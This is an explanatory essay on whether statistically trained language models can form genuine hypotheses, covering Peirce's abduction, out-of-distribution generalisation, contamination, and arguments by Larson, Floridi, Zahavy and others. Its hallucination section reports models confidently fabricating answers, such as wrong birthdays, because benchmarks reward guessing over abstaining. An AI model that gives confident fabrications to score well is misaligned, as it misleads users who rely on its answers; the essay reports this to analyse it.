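# Can a statistical learner guess? The argument and the evidence from out-of-distribution generalisation in large language models

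## What guessing, statistical learning and "out of distribution" mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. It learns to predict from a very large collection of text rather than from rules written by its developers. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit that text. Some critics hold that because such a model learns from regularities in data, it cannot make a genuine guess, meaning a hypothesis that goes beyond the data. Their opponents answer that trained models already solve problems unlike those in their training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution generalisation. The two sides often mean different things by "guess", and "unlike the training data" covers several different situations.

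### Peirce on hypotheses

The usual account of guessing as a kind of reasoning comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. His posthumous collection *Chance, Love, and Logic* (1923) includes an 1878 essay that illustrates three kinds of inference with bags of beans. In deduction, someone knows that all the beans in a bag are white and that a handful came from that bag, and concludes with certainty that the handful is white. In induction, someone draws a handful from the bag, finds it white and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. In the third kind, someone sees a handful of white beans on a table, looks through the bags in the room, finds one that holds only white beans and concludes that the handful came from that bag. Peirce called this inference "hypothesis", later "abduction", and described its conclusion as "a fair guess".

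Induction and abduction both go beyond what the reasoner has seen, but Peirce distinguished them by their conclusions. Induction extends an observed pattern to more facts of the same kind, while abduction hypothesises a fact of a different kind, often one that nobody could observe directly. He imagined an anonymous text on a torn sheet, and a scrap in a suspect's desk whose torn edge fits it exactly. Induction supports only the prediction that the two edges also match in finer irregularities not yet examined. The conclusion that the suspect wrote the text is a hypothesis. Peirce allowed that an induction pushed far past the range of observation becomes somewhat like a hypothesis, and he thought that most theories in physics were mixtures of the two.

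In 1903 he gave abduction the form that later writers usually cite. Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026), in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of abductive reasoning in language models, illustrate it with a browser error:

1. A surprising fact C turns up. (The browser shows an error.)
2. If A were true, C would be just what one expects. (If the Wi-Fi were down, the browser would show an error.)
3. So there is some reason to suspect A. (Perhaps the Wi-Fi is down.)

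The third line licenses a suspicion and no more. In Peirce's mature view, as Bellucci and Pietarinen (2020), in *Peirce on the Justification of Abduction*, reconstruct it, abduction only opens an inquiry: deduction then works out what else would have to be true, and induction checks whether it is. Paavola (2005), in *Peircean abduction*, collects the passages where Peirce treated abduction as close to guessing, or even as the same thing. (Why human guesses succeed as often as they do was a separate puzzle for him, and he appealed to an instinct.)

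The schema's second line already contains A, so anyone who follows the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Harry Frankfurt raised this objection in 1958 against Peirce's claim that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces new ideas, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*. Salimi and colleagues deal with the problem by separating hypothesis generation, which produces candidate explanations, from hypothesis selection, which chooses among them. Inference to the best explanation, a term Gilbert Harman introduced in 1965, means accepting the hypothesis that explains the evidence better than its rivals do, so it mostly concerns selection. A program could in principle be good at selecting and poor at generating, or the reverse.

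### Three senses of "guess"

Peirce's examples of abduction range from the trivial to the momentous, which is one reason arguments about machine guessing go wrong. Bellucci and Pietarinen illustrate his early theory with someone who sees a horned, bearded, cloven-hoofed animal chewing the cud and infers that it is a goat. The inference could be wrong, since the animal might be a Siberian ibex. Software that labels photographs routinely produces conclusions of the same outward form. The momentous examples include a theory that changed what physicists thought a gas was. It helps to have three separate terms.

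A weak guess is an answer that someone gives under uncertainty, such as the likeliest-looking option in a quiz.

A middle guess is a hypothesis that goes beyond what the observations imply but uses only concepts the guesser already has. Peirce once landed at a seaport in a Turkish province and met a man on horseback, surrounded by four riders holding a canopy over his head. He could think of nobody but the governor who would receive such an honour, so he inferred that the man was the governor. Geologists reason in the same way when they find fish fossils far inland and suppose that the sea once covered the land. Neither conclusion requires a new concept, but either could be false even if the observations are correct.

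A strong guess introduces a new explanatory concept or new basic assumptions. Peirce illustrated this by comparing two pieces of physics. In the first, a physicist measures the volume v of a mass of water at several temperatures t and fits the formula v = 1 + at + bt² + ct³, choosing a, b and c to match the measurements. The formula predicts the volume at other temperatures within the measured range, but does not explain why the volume changes. The second is the kinetic theory of gases, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738. It starts from a comparable regularity, Boyle's law, which says that doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume. Bernoulli's theory explains the law by supposing that a gas consists of tiny, fast-moving particles, far apart, which produce pressure by hitting the piston. When the gas is squeezed into half the space, they hit it more often. The theory also accounts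 for small departures from the law, since real particles take up room and attract one another slightly. Whether this is purely a strong guess is debatable, because the idea of small moving particles is older than Bernoulli. How new a concept has to be is a matter of judgement, so any claim that a machine has made a strong guess is open to the same dispute.

Language models make guesses in the weak sense. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it produced three different dates, all wrong. They attribute this partly to how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so an answer with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the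 ten popular benchmarks (standard test sets) they examined work like this. If a wrong answer instead lost t/(1 − t) points, a model with probability c of being right would have an expected score of c − (1 − c) · t/(1 − t) from answering, which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t at 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, and answering scores better than abstaining on average only above 90 per cent confidence. The claim that machines cannot guess is therefore false in the weak sense of "guess", and its defenders must have one of the richer senses in mind.

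### How developers train and run a language model

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text. The training procedure then shifts the model's internal numbers slightly, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. For a text x made of the tokens w₁, w₂, … wₙ, the quantity to make small is

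loss(x) = − log p(w₁) − log p(w₂ | w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

averaged over the training texts. Each p is the probability that the model gave to the actual token, given all the tokens before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6. The average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which texts really continue in each way. Kalai and colleagues argue that the word-by-word format matters little from a statistical point of view, since one can write any probability distribution over whole texts as a series of next-word probabilities. On their analysis the errors come from fitting the distribution of language, whatever the format.

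Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's, so a model that matches frequencies and has not learned that birthday can at best spread its probability over the calendar, and a date drawn from that spread is usually wrong. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for such facts. If 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should err on at least about 20 per cent of birthday facts. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of observations that had occurred only once. The bound applies to calibrated models, roughly in the sense that a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days she gave a 70 per cent chance of rain. It does not apply to every program, since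 one that answers "I don't know" to everything never errs.

To produce text, the software picks one token using the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. In *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), who deny that language models perform abduction, describe two ways to pick the token. The software can take the most probable token every time, or it can sample with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. At temperature T, it raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. At a temperature of 0.5, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, while a temperature above 1 makes the probabilities more even. Sampling explains why the same question can get different answers. Sampling alone does not amount to forming a hypothesis,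 because a random draw can make a text unusual without making it explain anything.

Many models also write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer. Each step becomes part of the text from which the model predicts the next token, so later steps can use the results of earlier ones. Kalai and colleagues give a small example. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the right answer, 1. (The letters are hard to see for a language model, which receives the word as a few chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K.)

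After pretraining, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model now writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each answer a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded answers more probable. Training aims to maximise the average of R(q, y), where q is a question, y is a complete answer written by the model, and R is the reward. The reward may come from a second model trained on human preferences. People who compare answers often prefer the confident and fluent one, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) traces some confident fabrication to this bias. The reward may instead come from checking whether the final number matches the known solution or whether code passes its tests.

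Rewarding a model for results changes what it learns from. No human text prescribes the steps, and a line of reasoning that no person ever wrote becomes more probable if it reaches the right result, provided the model produces it at least occasionally. Kalai and colleagues reprint a comparison in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so after it, as one would expect if the later stage trains the model towards a different target. "It only imitates text" is therefore a fair description of pretraining, but not of a model that has also learned from results. Whether learning from results helps with middle or strong guesses is a separate question. Reinforcement learning still adjusts probabilities using data, although the model generates much of that data itself.

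### The training distribution and ways of leaving it

Statistical theory treats training examples as draws from a probability distribution, the training distribution. A test case is out of distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different one. For a large language model, the training distribution is the mixture of web pages, books, code and other material the developers collected, and nobody can write it down. An OOD sentence is not necessarily impossible under the model, since a language model gives almost any sentence some tiny probability. Readers therefore learn little from the label "OOD" unless they also know what differs between training and test. Four kinds of difference come up often.

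| What changes | In training | In the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New inputs, same rule | The volume of water between 10 and 50 °C | The volume at 80 °C |
| New combinations of known parts | "Red square" and "blue circle" | "Red circle" |
| Greater length | Sums of numbers with up to 5 digits | Sums of numbers with 20 digits |
| A new rule | Sums in base ten, where 7 + 5 = 12 | Sums in base eight, where 7 + 5 = 14 |

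Researchers call success on new combinations "compositional generalisation" and success on longer problems "length generalisation". As long as the rule stays the same, a learner that has found it can succeed on very strange inputs, while a learner that has found a shortcut which happened to work in training will fail. A change of rule is a different kind of problem, because nothing in a stack of base-ten sums could show that the examiner has switched to base eight. The learner needs further evidence, such as an instruction or a few worked examples in the prompt. If it gets only examples, it has to form a hypothesis about the new rule, which would be a middle guess for a learner that already has the concept of a number base.

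Real test questions seldom fit into just one row, and a model can fail an unusual question for some other reason than its being unusual. Kalai and colleagues mention "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" as a question that may be rare in training data, and that some models may fail for that reason. They consider the same explanation for errors in letter counting, but think it is the lesser factor, because models that write out their reasoning count letters correctly. Distance from the training data is also a matter of degree. *PhantomBench* (2026), a test that asks models about concepts that do not exist, cites several earlier studies in which models fabricated more about concepts that were rarer in their training data. It reports that models treat invented concepts much as they treat rare ones.

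### Contamination

A tester needs to know what the training data contained to call a test case new, and for most commercial models only the developer can find that out. Contamination is the presence of test problems, or close copies of them, in the training data. When it occurs, a model may score well because it memorised the answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program that only reproduced random documents from an error-free training set would never make an error, so the absence of errors does not prove generalisation.

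Searching the training text for the test questions helps only in part, because a search for exact wording misses a paraphrase, a translation, or the same puzzle with other names and numbers. Testers can instead write fresh problems after a model's training has ended, keep their problems secret, or train small models from scratch on data they made themselves. The last method gives the firmest answer because the testers know exactly what each model has seen, but these models are much smaller than the ones people use. A fresh problem may still be new only in its wording, if many textbooks already explain how to solve it.

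It is harder to test whether a model guessed a hypothesis than whether it guessed a quiz answer, because the best-known hypotheses appear throughout the training text. A current model, asked why doubling the pressure on a gas halves its volume, will describe particles striking a piston. This was a bold conjecture when Bernoulli made it in 1738, but a model trained on physics textbooks is most likely recalling it. The wording of the answer doesn't show whether the model guessed or recalled.

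## The argument that statistical systems cannot guess

Some critics think we can tell whether a language model can guess from how it is made, without testing it. Their argument has four steps.

1. Training extracts regularities from data.
2. A system made in this way can produce only what those regularities contain.
3. A genuine guess goes beyond the regularities in the data.
4. So the system cannot make a genuine guess.

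Premise 1 describes pretraining fairly well and reinforcement learning more loosely. The first problem is that "data" could mean either the prompt or the training text. When Peirce took the man under the canopy for the governor, his conclusion went beyond what he saw at the seaport, but not beyond everything he had ever learned, since he relied on a general belief about who receives such honours. For a language model, the prompt corresponds to the scene at the seaport, and the training text corresponds to Peirce's earlier life. A model that made a middle guess would go beyond the prompt while drawing on its training text, and premise 2 doesn't rule that out. Only a strong guess has to go beyond the concepts or basic assumptions in the training text. The argument therefore looks more promising against strong guesses, but its best-known version is about ordinary common sense.

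### Larson on induction and abduction

Erik Larson, a computer scientist who has founded two AI companies, gave that version in his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, which came out before ChatGPT. TechTalks' *Abductive inference*, a review of the book with an interview, gives an example of what he thinks machines lack. Someone steps outside, sees a wet street and thinks it has rained. But the sun is shining and the pavement is dry, so she drops the idea, notices a street-cleaning tanker parked down the road and concludes that it washed the street. This is a middle guess, since everyone already has the concept of a street-cleaning tanker. Larson holds that people make such guesses all the time, for instance in conversation or on the way to buy milk.

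His case against machines is largely a survey of what researchers have tried. Early researchers wrote rules by hand, and their programs deduced conclusions from them. Machine learning took over after about 2000, and Larson classes it as induction because it infers future cases from past ones. In the Mind Matters interview *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (2021), he compares a program that recommends films to someone who has seen only white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Such a program has trouble with anything new. Some researchers aimed at abduction directly, but Larson regards abductive logic programming, from the 1980s and 1990s, as a variant of deduction. He calls Bayesian networks, which compute the probabilities of possible causes, "abduction in name only". He also told TechTalks that combining deduction with induction cannot produce abduction, because the three are formally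 distinct.

That last step is weaker than it looks, because a machine built by induction could still perform abduction even if the two are different forms of inference. Sorting a list, for example, is a different operation from comparing two numbers, but a program can sort a list just by comparing pairs and swapping them. To rule out abduction by such a machine, Larson needs premise 2, which he put to TechTalks as the claim that with learning from data "the inferences have to be in the data".

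A review of Larson's book from the Independent Institute reduces his case to the argument that human-level intelligence requires abduction and nobody knows how to program abduction, so computers don't have human-level intelligence. The reviewer objects that Larson shows only that programming abduction is hard, and suggests changing "Can't" to "Don't" in the book's subtitle, "Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do". Also, the fact that developers don't know how to write a procedure for abduction doesn't show that training won't produce one.

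William Dembski, a mathematician and a prominent advocate of intelligent design, tried to explain why abduction is hard to program. In Mind Matters' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences* (2021), he asked why a bank official is a more relevant suspect than the local ice cream vendor when documents go missing. He wrote that abduction depends on relevance and that nobody had any idea how to program it.

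Two years later Dembski tested two chatbots and changed his mind, as he recounts in Mind Matters' *Inferring the Best Explanation Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He gave them a story about Fred, a concert pianist who is playing in his friend Joe's bar when he suddenly has to stop. Joe puts a gun to Fred's head. Fred thanks him and plays on, and nobody in the bar minds. The first explanation from ChatGPT, running GPT-4, was that Fred had a rare condition that made him freeze, that a jolt of fear released him, and that the locals knew about it. When Dembski added the word "hiccups", its explanation was that Joe was trying to scare the hiccups away. The first explanation from Google's Bard was that Joe was protecting Fred from a rowdy crowd. Even after the hint, its answer included the question of why Joe thought a gun would help.

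This evidence comes from one story and two programs. The story resembles an old riddle in which a barman cures a customer's hiccups by pulling a gun, so ChatGPT's training text may well have contained something similar. But ChatGPT's first answer, before the hint, was already the kind of relevant hypothesis that Dembski had thought nobody could program. Both programs learned statistically from large amounts of text, so statistical training alone can't explain Bard's failure.

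### Process and performance

A colleague of Dembski's suggested that ChatGPT might work differently from people, by weighing far more hypotheses than a person could, much as a chess program beats every human player by examining millions of positions. On this view, people are still the more impressive guessers because they manage with much less information. The suggestion shifts the question from what the machine achieves to how it achieves it, and premise 2 can be read as a claim about either.

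If premise 2 is read as a claim about performance, it means that people can make some guesses that statistical systems cannot produce, which experiments can test. Larson made such a claim in Mind Matters in 2021, when he said that a program could not work out what to say next in a conversation by taking in a million earlier ones. Chatbots have since proved this wrong for ordinary conversation.

Premise 2 can be read as a claim about process. On this reading, a statistical system produces everything by statistical operations, so nothing it produces is a genuine guess. No output could refute this. It may be true, but it is partly a decision about how to use the word "guess". We can't infer from it which problems a model will fail, just as a chess player who learns that her opponent is a computer has no reason to expect weaker moves.

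In many of their arguments, the critics describe how a statistical system works and then predict how well it will perform. To support that prediction, they need to explain why a system that works this way can't produce the results they rule out.

In *After AI*, an essay from about 2026, Larson writes that Anthropic took his book as training material, and that its model then "impressively went about answering" the hard language questions he had posed there. (He is part of a class action against Anthropic.) But he does not conclude that machines have mastered abduction. In his view, developers captured an enormous amount of human writing for programs to regurgitate, and nobody learned anything about how human intelligence works. The publisher's description of his next book, *Augmented Human Intelligence*, written with Ng, still uses the phrase "statistical induction at scale".

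His best reply is that questions from a book in the training text no longer test anything, especially if the book discusses their answers. That is a fair complaint about contamination, but it doesn't defend the claim about conversation, since people talk to chatbots every day about things that happened to them that morning. He can also reply that the book's stated target was the belief that human-level AI is inevitable, as the Independent Institute review points out. Neither reply shows that a statistical system cannot make middle guesses.

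### A stochastic core with an abductive appearance

Floridi and colleagues develop the process version. They say that a language model has a "stochastic core", meaning that it only produces likely continuations. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Murray Shanahan: a model asked who first walked on the Moon answers "Neil Armstrong" because those words most commonly follow such a question in its training text. They say that its output has an "abductive appearance", meaning that it often reads like inference to the best explanation. Asked why a car might not start on a cold morning, a model may mention a weak battery and thickened oil, then name the battery as the most likely cause. On their account, it is stringing together probable sentences about car trouble, and the closing verdict reproduces a conversational habit learned from human writers.

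Floridi and colleagues call hypothesis generation "weak abduction" and hypothesis selection "strong abduction". Strong abduction in this sense does not require a strong guess, since choosing the battery involves no new concept. In their invented example, someone finds Bob unconscious on the kitchen floor beside spilt coffee. The model's answer gives two explanations, that he slipped or that he fainted and dropped the cup, and favours the first. They write that the answer "clearly shows weak abduction" and attempts the strong kind, yet they also deny that models do any abductive reasoning. These statements are compatible only if the first describes the text and the second describes what produced it. They accept that a model's hypothesis may be identical to a person's, and suggest that the difference in process matters to whether the hypothesis is justified, but perhaps not to its content.

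They answer five objections, and the first and fourth are about the comparison with abduction itself. The first is that models don't infer anything, so the comparison is misguided. They reply that it is a useful analogy because the resemblance comes systematically from training on human explanations. The fourth is that the comparison flatters models, whose answers are often incoherent. They reply that larger models trained on more text are more coherent, as one would expect if the resemblance had a systematic source.

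Tasks on which models beat people, such as some abstract analogy puzzles, pose a more serious challenge. Floridi and colleagues compare the model to a student who has studied many worked solutions and can solve a new problem in the same format. They say that people can adapt to an unfamiliar twist in the problem, while the model may fail. This explanation could easily become unfalsifiable if every success were taken to show that the format was familiar and every failure that the model never understood. But experimenters can test the prediction about unfamiliar twists by changing the format and giving the new version to both people and models.

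They concede a good deal in answering the objection that models have no knowledge of causes. They say that text contains an enormous number of causal relations, so a model asked what might have caused smoke will answer "fire", and not merely because the two words often occur together, but that it has no experience of pushing a cup off a table and watching it fall. The last objection is that other kinds of model might differ. They reply that GPT-5.1, whose hidden reasoning steps are also generated tokens, still works by completing text, and that if developers had to add an "abduction engine" to a future model, this would confirm that present ones lack abduction. It would, but they don't say what to conclude if models of the present kind keep improving without one.

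Floridi and colleagues also object that models propose explanations without checking them against reality. This is a real defect in an adviser, but on Peirce's mature view the checking comes after abduction. In *AI and abduction*, a contributor to an email list of Peirce scholars also faults language models for not testing their guesses, and adds that they can't state which of their claims are guesses. He still holds that machine learning makes abductions, most of them trivial and error-prone like ours.

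The concession that does most damage to the general argument concerns Bayesian networks. Such a network stores how common each disease is and how probable each symptom is, given each disease. It then applies Bayes' rule,

P(h | e) ∝ P(e | h) × P(h)

where h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and ∝ means "is proportional to". Suppose disease A affects 1 per cent of patients and produces a certain symptom in 90 per cent of them, while disease B affects 10 per cent and produces it in 30 per cent. For a patient with the symptom, A scores 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and B scores 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, so B is the better bet although A predicts the symptom more strongly. Floridi and colleagues say that a network which picks the most probable cause in this way is effectively performing inference to the best explanation. Larson, as it happens, withholds the title from the same kind of program. If Floridi and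 colleagues are right, then a purely statistical calculation can choose an explanation, and being statistical is not what stops a language model from doing so.

The best reply from proponents of the argument is that a diagnostic network's probabilities are about diseases, whereas a language model's are about words. (The network's designers supplied the list of diseases, so it selects hypotheses but never generates one.) But this reply assumes that nothing inside a language model represents diseases or anything else in the world, and the training method alone doesn't establish that.

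### From statistical training to surface statistics

Training scores a model on its predictions but does not prescribe how the model arrives at them. Suppose developers train two programs to continue lines such as "37 + 45 =". One stores every sum in its training data, while the other learns to add the digits and carry. Both score perfectly on the training sums, but only the second is reliable on new ones. Training a model on statistics therefore does not entail that it computes only surface statistics, nor that it computes anything more, since it may well have learned the table. Researchers can find out which it has learned only by testing it on new cases or by looking inside it.

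Premise 2 is ambiguous for the same reason. If "what the regularities contain" means the sequences of words in the training text, the premise is false, because language models generate meaningful sequences that occur nowhere in that text, as the philosopher of science Pietsch points out. He argues that they do so by inferring general laws. If the phrase also covers everything that follows from applying such laws to new cases, premise 2 may be true, but then it allows many middle guesses. Pietsch calls this process induction, so his point doesn't directly support the idea that models introduce new concepts.

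A subtler version of premise 2 is based on frequency. The management paper *Mean Articulation Machines* argues that models favour whatever occurs most often in their training data, and that the software which picks each token seldom strays from the most probable ones. The paper concludes that rare formulations, from which scientific novelty often comes, hardly ever reach the output, so models cannot make breakthroughs. The bias is real and may well make models conventional, but a series of common tokens can still form an uncommon text. A sentence of 20 tokens, each of which had a probability of 0.5 when it was picked, has an overall probability of about one in a million. A sentence can therefore be entirely new even if every token in it was probable, and a series of ordinary steps can lead to an unusual conclusion. The paper itself calls the ultimate extent of extrapolation unknown and heavily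 debated, which fits its evidence better than a fixed limit does.

### General relativity and the missing jump

None of this shows that a model could make a strong guess, which is the kind at issue in *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026). Tom Zahavy works at Google DeepMind, and the machine-learning conference ICML has listed the paper as *Position: LLMs can't jump*. The title comes from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist starts from sense experience, jumps to a set of axioms, and then deduces consequences that experience can test. Zahavy thinks that machines are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but that language models are structurally incapable of the jump.

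His case study is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Many machine-learning researchers think of discovery as compression, the search for a short program that reproduces the observations. Zahavy replies that in 1907, when Einstein began, the existing program, Newton's theory, already predicted the motions of bodies extremely well. It assumed that the mass that resists a push equals the mass that gravity pulls on, and experimenters had confirmed this to one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers blamed on an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. The best evidence for the new theory, such as the bending of starlight by the Sun, came after Einstein had finished it. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost none to reduce, so it would have had no reason to rebuild physics and might have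 added a planet instead.

Zahavy traces the theory instead to what Einstein called his happiest thought, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. In a related thought experiment, a physicist stands in a sealed lift that accelerates through empty space. When he lets go of several objects, the floor rushes up to meet them, so they all seem to fall at the same rate, whatever they are made of. From inside, the physicist can't tell the lift's acceleration from gravity. Einstein concluded that the two were the same phenomenon, which became the equivalence principle. Zahavy calls this "manipulative abduction", the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for finding a hypothesis by acting on a real or imagined situation. Zahavy argues that language offered Einstein no template for it, and Einstein reported that words seemed to play no part in his thinking.

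The rest of the work was closer to what machines already do. By 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had found nearly the right equations, but they discarded them because they wrongly believed the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. It took two years to correct the mistake. Zahavy thinks a current language model, given Einstein's physical assumptions, could plausibly derive the theory and weed out such errors, but he denies that it could have come up with the assumptions.

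The history does show that reducing prediction error on astronomical data would not have led to general relativity, but it is less clear that this counts against language models. Developers train them to predict text, and the physics literature of 1907 contained arguments as well as measurements. Ernst Mach's arguments, for example, helped persuade Einstein that uniformly moving observers should have no special status. On Zahavy's own account, Einstein was driven by a conflict between Newton's gravity, which acted instantly at a distance, and electromagnetism, which worked through fields. That conflict was a signal, though it did not come from wrong predictions, and Zahavy accepts that an AI system could find conflicts of this kind by searching the literature, much as a program finds faulty code.

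The relevant data were also available. Einstein said that his happiest thought gave a deep physical meaning to the "uncommonly peculiar experimental law" that all bodies fall alike. Newton's theory fitted that law perfectly but only as a coincidence. In Peirce's terms, the law was the surprising fact, and the equivalence principle made it expected. Zahavy is right that a system which only reduces its errors would not detect a coincidence it already predicts. But this doesn't settle whether a trained model could detect one when prompted to look for one, because the model is then no longer adjusting itself to reduce an error.

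He considers the reply that Einstein was compressing theories rather than data, by bringing gravity and inertia under one principle. He answers that the simplicity shows only afterwards. Einstein reached the finished theory through curved geometry, which made things more complicated before it made them simpler, and through several sets of wrong equations. That is a good objection to any method that accepts only immediate improvements. But some search methods keep a worse candidate for a while, and the history of one theory can't show how all of them would have done. Einstein's bodily imagination explains how he reached the principle, but it doesn't show that this was the only way to reach it. A direct test would need a model that had not been trained on any text about relativity.

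### What world models would change

Zahavy's remedy is a world model, a program that simulates an environment. He sees little promise in programs that only generate video, such as Google's Veo. He writes that they show an apple falling because unsupported objects usually fall in the training footage, not because the program models gravity. He has more hope for Genie, which generates environments in which a user or another program can act. To repeat Einstein's thought experiment, a machine would have to be able to cut the lift's cable and see what happens.

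But Genie also learns from data. Zahavy writes that it "learns an action space", the set of actions possible in the environment, and his description of Veo as showing whatever usually followed such an action in training could apply to Genie too. If a descendant of Genie made the jump, a system that had extracted regularities from data would have made a strong guess, and premise 2 would be false. His argument is therefore against training on text without sensory grounding, not against statistical learning in general.

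Zahavy could accept this and reply that acting in an environment provides a different kind of evidence from reading about it, because it shows what would happen if something changed. That is a reasonable claim about which data a scientist needs, but the remedy still has two problems. First, a simulator that has learned from scenes on Earth may go wrong in a lift in deep space, which is far outside its training distribution. Second, a simulation supplies more experience, but in his abstract he calls turning a simulation into formal axioms the critical bottleneck.

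His claim has also become narrower than "language models cannot guess". According to The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might*, he concedes that language models can do ordinary abduction, which means picking the most plausible of several known explanations, as a doctor does with symptoms. In his own paper he says that ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require inferring a hidden rule from two to five examples, already tests the leap to an explanation, though not the imagined experience that comes before it. By that description, any program that reliably solves new ARC puzzles makes such leaps. His remaining claim is about strong guesses in the physical sciences, and he expressly limits his proposal to those sciences.

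### Deutsch and the creation of explanations

The physicist David Deutsch has inspired a version of the argument that does not depend on the senses. He regards people as "universal explainers", able to create explanations that no past data contained, and he follows the philosopher Karl Popper in denying that anyone derives theories from observations. Critics who apply this to language models say that a model can only remix what others have written, and that nobody can program a computer to create explanations before understanding how people do it. "Guess" here means a strong guess. Deutsch thinks a computer could in principle do anything a brain does, but that we lack a theory of how creativity works.

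Language models are evidence against the demand for a theory first, because developers trained them to write fluently even though linguists still don't have a full account of how people produce sentences. Someone who holds Deutsch's view can answer that fluency was a special case. Developers could score a model's sentences against billions of human ones, but there is nothing to compare a new explanation with, and without a theory of what makes an explanation good, nobody knows what to reward. This argument is better than the one about remixing, but it applies more to some fields than others. A proof checker can check a new proof, and laboratory experiments can test a prediction. The argument is strongest for ideas like the equivalence principle, whose decisive tests came years later.

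## Why data alone never settle what to predict next

Data about some cases never determine the answer for a case outside them, so any program that predicts a new case has to add something the data don't contain. The claim that a statistical system can produce only what the regularities in its data contain is therefore false even of systems much simpler than a language model. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) show this in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* with an example small enough to check by hand.

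### Eight kinds of oatmeal

A bowl of oatmeal is hot or cold, bright or dull in colour, and smelly or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. A learner has to predict which kinds are tasty. A rule labels each kind as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Suppose the learner has tried six kinds and found none tasty, and the two untried kinds are both hot and bright, one smelly and one not. The six observations eliminate 252 of the 256 rules. The other four fit everything the learner has seen, and they include every possible way of labelling the two untried kinds.

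The learner can make four different predictions about those two bowls. The table gives the number it gets right in each case.

| True rule | Predicts neither tasty | Predicts only the smelly one | Predicts only the odourless one | Predicts both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No bowl is tasty | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hot, bright, smelly bowls are tasty | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Hot, bright, odourless bowls are tasty | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
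| All hot, bright bowls are tasty | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every learner, whatever its method, falls into one of these columns, and every column averages one correct prediction out of two, the same as tossing a coin. Trying a seventh bowl would leave two rules that disagree about the eighth, and the average for the eighth would again be one half.

The general result is one of the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s. Let A be any learning algorithm, S any set of training cases that leaves some cases out, and f the true rule, drawn from all possible rules with equal probability. For yes-or-no labels,

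average over f of (A's error rate on cases outside S) = 1/2

Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent. In cross-validation, a standard way to choose between methods, a researcher sets some of the data aside and keeps the method that predicts them best. On Wolpert's reading, the researcher would be just as justified in keeping the method that predicts them worst.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion because it depends on giving every rule the same probability. Drawing one of the 256 rules at random is the same as tossing a separate coin for each kind of bowl, so six bowls carry no information about the other two. Averaging in this way therefore means assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the weaker conclusion that no learner working from data alone does well in every possible world. Every learner has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it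 prefer one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, likewise argues that scientists' preference for cross-validation must correspond to some assumption about which rules are more probable.

### Preferring the simple rule

The most familiar inductive bias is a preference for simple rules. A crude measure of simplicity is the number of features a rule uses. "No bowl is tasty" uses none, "all hot, bright bowls are tasty" uses two, and the other two surviving rules use three each. If a learner halves a rule's weight for every feature in it, the weights are 1, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Rescaled to sum to one, they become 2/3, 1/6, 1/12 and 1/12.

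Bayes' rule multiplies each rule's weight by the probability that the rule gave to the evidence. All four rules gave the six observations probability 1, so the evidence leaves the ratios between their weights unchanged. By its own estimate, a learner that predicts "neither tasty" will now get 1.5 of the two bowls right on average, instead of 1. This improvement comes entirely from the weights the learner had before it tasted anything.

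If all hot, bright bowls are in fact tasty, the same preference leads this learner to get both of the last two bowls wrong, even though the true rule is the second simplest of the four. The number of features in a rule also depends on vocabulary, since a cook with a single word for "hot and bright" would count only one feature in this rule.

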